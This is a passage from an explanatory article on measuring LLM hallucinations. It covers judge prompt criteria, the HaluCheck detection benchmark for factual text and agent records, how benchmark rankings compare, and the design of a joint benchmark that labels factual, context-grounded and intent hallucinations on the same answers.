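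The two prompts also differed in length and structure, so the team ran a control with GPT-5-mini. They wrote a short and a structured version of each criterion and applied all four prompts to the 900 answers. The table gives the share of answers the judge marked as hallucinated, calculated from the error counts, with kappa in brackets. The human annotator marked 45% as hallucinated.

| Criterion | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
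|---|---|---|
| Reference faithfulness | 73% (0.409) | 78% (0.305) |
| Factual correctness | 44% (0.714) | 44% (0.739) |

Changing the criterion therefore mattered far more than changing the format. The team also removed the additional material from answers and applied the faithfulness prompt again. The judge then wrongly marked 23.2% of factually correct answers as hallucinated, down from 52.9%, so true additions caused much but not all of the disagreement.

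The study used answers from only three small models, and a length limit cut off 28.7% of those answers mid-sentence. GPT-5-mini agreed less with the human annotator on the truncated answers than on complete ones, with kappas of 0.53 and 0.80 under the factual prompt. Changing the criterion still helped in both groups. With Llama-3-8B as the judge, the factual prompt mostly replaced one kind of error with another, so a clear criterion isn't enough if the judge can't apply it.

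These results support labeling each kind of hallucination separately, which doesn't require separate questions for each. The judges applied both criteria to the same answers, so the researchers could see where the two gave different verdicts.

### Detecting errors in texts and agent records

Detection benchmarks test whether a model can find hallucinations in existing text, not how often it produces them. HaluCheck, by Qiu and colleagues, contains about 42,000 pairs of correct and altered items in English and Chinese. For the factual part, LLMs changed names, numbers and other details in Wikipedia passages and answers to factual questions. For the agent part, they altered one step in a record of an agent's work and then adjusted the later steps to fit.

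The team tested 14 models, which could also answer "uncertain" for half a point. The table shows the best accuracy on each task.

| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Altered factual text | 84.9% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 84.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Agent records | 72.4% (GPT-5.4) | 64.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

On Chinese agent records, the other 13 models scored between 45.6% and 54.9%, which is about what guessing would score if half the records were clean.

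Qiu and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between the tasks. A model can often recognise a false statement from what it learned in training, but to find an error in an agent's record it has to compare the request, the agent's actions and the results. This explanation is plausible, but the agent labels are also less reliable. In a manual review, about 98% of the alterations to texts were valid, compared with 92.2% of those to English agent records and 84.1% of those to Chinese ones.

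Some of the labels are debatable too. In one example, an agent looking for a science fiction film decides to check Australian productions first because the actor is Australian. The researchers inserted this plan and labelled it a subtle hallucination, but a person might consider it a sensible way to start the search.

Inserted errors may also differ from natural ones. For factual text, models that were more accurate on HaluCheck were usually more accurate on natural hallucinations, with correlations of 0.95 in English and 0.87 in Chinese. For English agent records, the correlation in accuracy was only 0.17. The share of hallucinated records that models caught correlated strongly, at 0.87, so differences in false-alarm rates may explain the low correlation in accuracy.

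Detecting errors and avoiding them seem to be related, at least for facts. Qiu and colleagues had the 14 models write descriptions in Chinese and checked the facts. Models that wrote more accurately were also better at locating errors in Chinese texts, with a rank correlation of 0.74. The researchers suspect that both tasks depend on the same memorised knowledge. They don't report this comparison for agents, so a low score for locating errors in agent records doesn't show that a model often makes such errors itself.

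HaluCheck doesn't cleanly separate context-grounded hallucination from intent hallucination. Under its prompt for agent records, any conflict with the user's intent, the tool definitions or the context counts as a hallucination. The data do distinguish three types of error, however, and reporting them separately gives some of the information missing from a single agent score. On average, models flagged 84% of the records with perception errors (misreported tool results), 82% of those with tool-use errors, such as the search for flights to Berlin, and 73% of those with planning errors.

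Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models on the HaluCheck benchmark to detect hallucinations. The models then did better on HaluCheck's test items but worse on outside tests of English text and agent records. They may have learned to recognise the errors inserted into HaluCheck instead of hallucinations in general.

### Do the same models do well on all three?

One benchmark would be enough for choosing a model if the same models always scored best on factual, document and instruction-following tests. No published study seems to have compared model rankings across all three.

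Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) provide a method for comparing benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety. Two tests of the same concept should rank models similarly, and more similarly than tests of different concepts do. For capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning, however, tests of different concepts often agreed as strongly as tests of the same concept. The fact that two benchmarks have different names is therefore weak evidence that they measure different abilities.

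Benchmarks with a similar design sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks that test the same concept. For example, if a factual test and an instruction-following test used the same LLM judge, their model rankings might agree partly because of the judge.

Even tests of the same failure can rank models differently. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compares fixed tests of factual question answering with newly generated questions. The two kinds of test agreed on which model was better in 77.9% of 190 pairs of models. A similar level of disagreement between a factual test and a document test would therefore not show that they measure different things.

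*Benchmark^2* (2026) reports results from two instruction-following tests, IFEval and IFBench, and from knowledge tests such as MMLU-Pro. But it compares rankings only within broad domains, and a knowledge test doesn't quite measure hallucination, since a model that declines to answer may score poorly without inventing anything.

In HaluCheck's published detection scores, the rank correlation between English factual text and English agent records is about 0.64 across 13 of the models. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks third on text but eleventh on agent records. Anthropic's tests of false premises and missing tools also rank Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in opposite orders.

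Even a perfect correlation between benchmark scores wouldn't show that the failures occur in the same answers. If stronger models make fewer factual errors and also miss fewer instructions, the two rankings will match, but each model might still make its factual errors in one set of answers and miss instructions in another. Checking this requires looking at individual answers.

### Why three rates don't give the overlap

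Separate benchmarks give a rate for each failure. Suppose a model has a factual hallucination rate of 20%, a context-grounded rate of 15% and an intent rate of 30%. A user might want to know how many answers have at least one of these problems. Writing the rates as *p*<sub>F</sub>, *p*<sub>C</sub> and *p*<sub>I</sub>, the most that can be said is

max(*p*<sub>F</sub>, *p*<sub>C</sub>, *p*<sub>I</sub>) ≤ *P*(any failure) ≤ min(1, *p*<sub>F</sub> + *p*<sub>C</sub> + *p*<sub>I</sub>)

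The share of faulty answers could therefore be anywhere from 30% to 65%. The table gives an example of each extreme, using the same three rates.

| Failures in the answer | As much overlap as possible | No overlap |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 15% | 0% |
| Factual and intent | 5% | 0% |
| Factual only | 0% | 20% |
| Context-grounded only | 0% | 15% |
| Intent only | 10% | 30% |
| None | 70% | 35% |

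The share of sound answers ranges from 35%, if no answer has more than one kind of failure, to 70%, if the failures overlap as much as possible. A developer might look for a common cause if the overlap is high, but each failure may need its own fix if there is none. If the failures were independent, 47.6% of the answers would be sound, but independence is unlikely because, for example, naming someone who doesn't meet a condition often implies something false about them.

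Knowing the request can narrow the range. If every prompt restricts the model to the supplied article, the 15% of answers with a context-grounded hallucination must be among the 30% with an intent hallucination, so between 30% and 50% of answers have at least one failure.

All these calculations assume that the three rates describe the same set of answers, which isn't true when each rate comes from a separate question set. An answer to a short factual question can't contradict a document if none was supplied, and a poem may contain no factual claims. Adding up rates from different tasks therefore doesn't give the failure rate of any real set of answers.

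Measuring the failures two at a time wouldn't fully solve the problem either. An answer can pass or fail the three checks in eight combinations. Their shares add up to 100%, so seven numbers are enough to determine all eight. The three separate failure rates provide three of those numbers, and the overlaps between pairs of failures provide three more. The seventh is the share of answers that fail all three checks, and measuring it requires all three labels on the same answers.

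### One set of answers with three labels

Some benchmarks already combine two checks. In the original FACTS Grounding test (Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), judges disqualified answers that didn't fulfil the user's request and checked whether the document supported the remaining answers. A joint benchmark would go further by keeping all the labels for every answer, including those that fail the first check.

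Consider the invented Apollo 11 article, which wrongly dates the landing to July 1968. A user writes "Using only this article, tell me in two sentences when Apollo 11 landed and who stepped out first". The model answers "Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. Michael Collins stayed in orbit." Graders would label each claim against the world and the article, and each requirement against the answer:

| Claim or requirement | World | Article | Request |
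|---|---|---|---|
| Claim: Apollo 11 landed in July 1969 | true | contradicted | |
| Claim: Collins stayed in orbit | true | not mentioned | |
| Requirement: the landing date in the article | | | unmet |
| Requirement: who stepped out first | | | unmet |
| Requirement: two sentences | | | met |
| Requirement: only the article | | | unmet |

The answer passes the factual check but fails the checks against the context and the user's request. A fact-checker would have found nothing wrong, and a grader who recorded only "hallucinated" would not have shown a developer what to fix.

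Graders would need a few more labels:

- whether the prompt contained the material it referred to, since "no article supplied" is different from "supported by the article"
- which source should prevail if the article and the facts disagree
- whether the answer implies a false claim without stating it
- whether the model admitted a gap, expressed doubt or declined to answer

The last label matters because a model can easily pass two of the checks by declining to answer. A model that answered "I'm not sure" to everything would produce no factual hallucinations and nothing unfaithful to the context, but it would be useless.

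Each question would need six versions. Researchers would supply the correct article, an altered one or none at all, and in each case either restrict the model to the article or let it use other knowledge. A set of 500 questions would therefore produce 3,000 answers per model. Comparing versions would show, for example, whether a model that ignores an altered date also fails to notice a missing article. The versions with the correct article would reveal needless refusals.

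Such a benchmark would take a lot of grading. If an answer contained four claims and the request had four requirements, graders would check each claim twice and each requirement once, making 12 judgements instead of one. For 3,000 such answers, that comes to 36,000 judgements per model. LLM judges could do most of this work, but people would still have to label a sample under each criterion to check the judges.

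Human labels are also imperfect. Valjakka and colleagues' annotators gave each answer one label and agreed on 90.3% of answers. With three labels per answer, two people would agree on all three for about 74% of answers, assuming the same agreement rate for each label and independent disagreements. Agreement would probably be lower for longer answers. The three best judges disagreed with the human annotator on 18% to 19% of complete answers of at least 96 tokens (fragments of text), compared with 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens.

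Xu and colleagues faced similar difficulties even though they knew which error each answer was supposed to contain. When two annotators checked 1,240 answers for their test set, only 66.37% met all the criteria, and the annotators agreed 80.56% of the time. They edited many of the others to make them usable. Each faulty answer in the final set has a single type of error, which is convenient for testing a detector but means the set can't show how often the types occur together.

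Judging errors could make the three kinds of hallucination seem to overlap when they don't. If a judge treats every statement missing from the article as false, a true addition will count as both a factual and a context-grounded hallucination. Using the same prompt for all three labels could have a similar effect, because a judge that has found one fault may be more likely to find another. Separate prompts or separate judges would reduce this risk.

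The overlap would also depend on how many requests restrict the model to the article, so researchers should report results separately for each type of request.

Measuring rare combinations of hallucinations would require large samples. If 5% of answers had both a factual and an intent hallucination, a sample of 1,000 answers would contain about 50 such cases, and the estimated rate would have a margin of error of roughly 1.4 percentage points. With 150 answers, there would be only seven or eight cases, and the margin would be about 3.5 points.

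With enough data, researchers could also test whether the three labels reflect separate abilities. Desai and colleagues describe a suitable method for pairs of benchmarks. They hide 20% of the results and predict them in two ways, first by assuming that each model has a single ability that applies to both benchmarks, and then by giving it a separate ability for each. They compare the predictions using AUC, a measure of how well a prediction separates passes from failures:

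ΔAUC = AUC<sub>separate</sub> − AUC<sub>shared</sub>

A value near zero means that one ability explains the results about as well as two. Using this measure on the labels of a joint benchmark would avoid a problem with comparing existing tests, which differ in both their questions and the kinds of failure they test.

Separate question sets would still help isolate the cause of an error. A question without a document tests what a model remembers, because the model has nothing to copy from. IFEval's requirements are simple enough for a program to score inexpensively and repeatably, and a large set of incomplete prompts can reveal a weakness that would rarely appear in ordinary use. Developers could use such tests to track a known problem, and a smaller joint set to find out how often users receive an answer with no problems.
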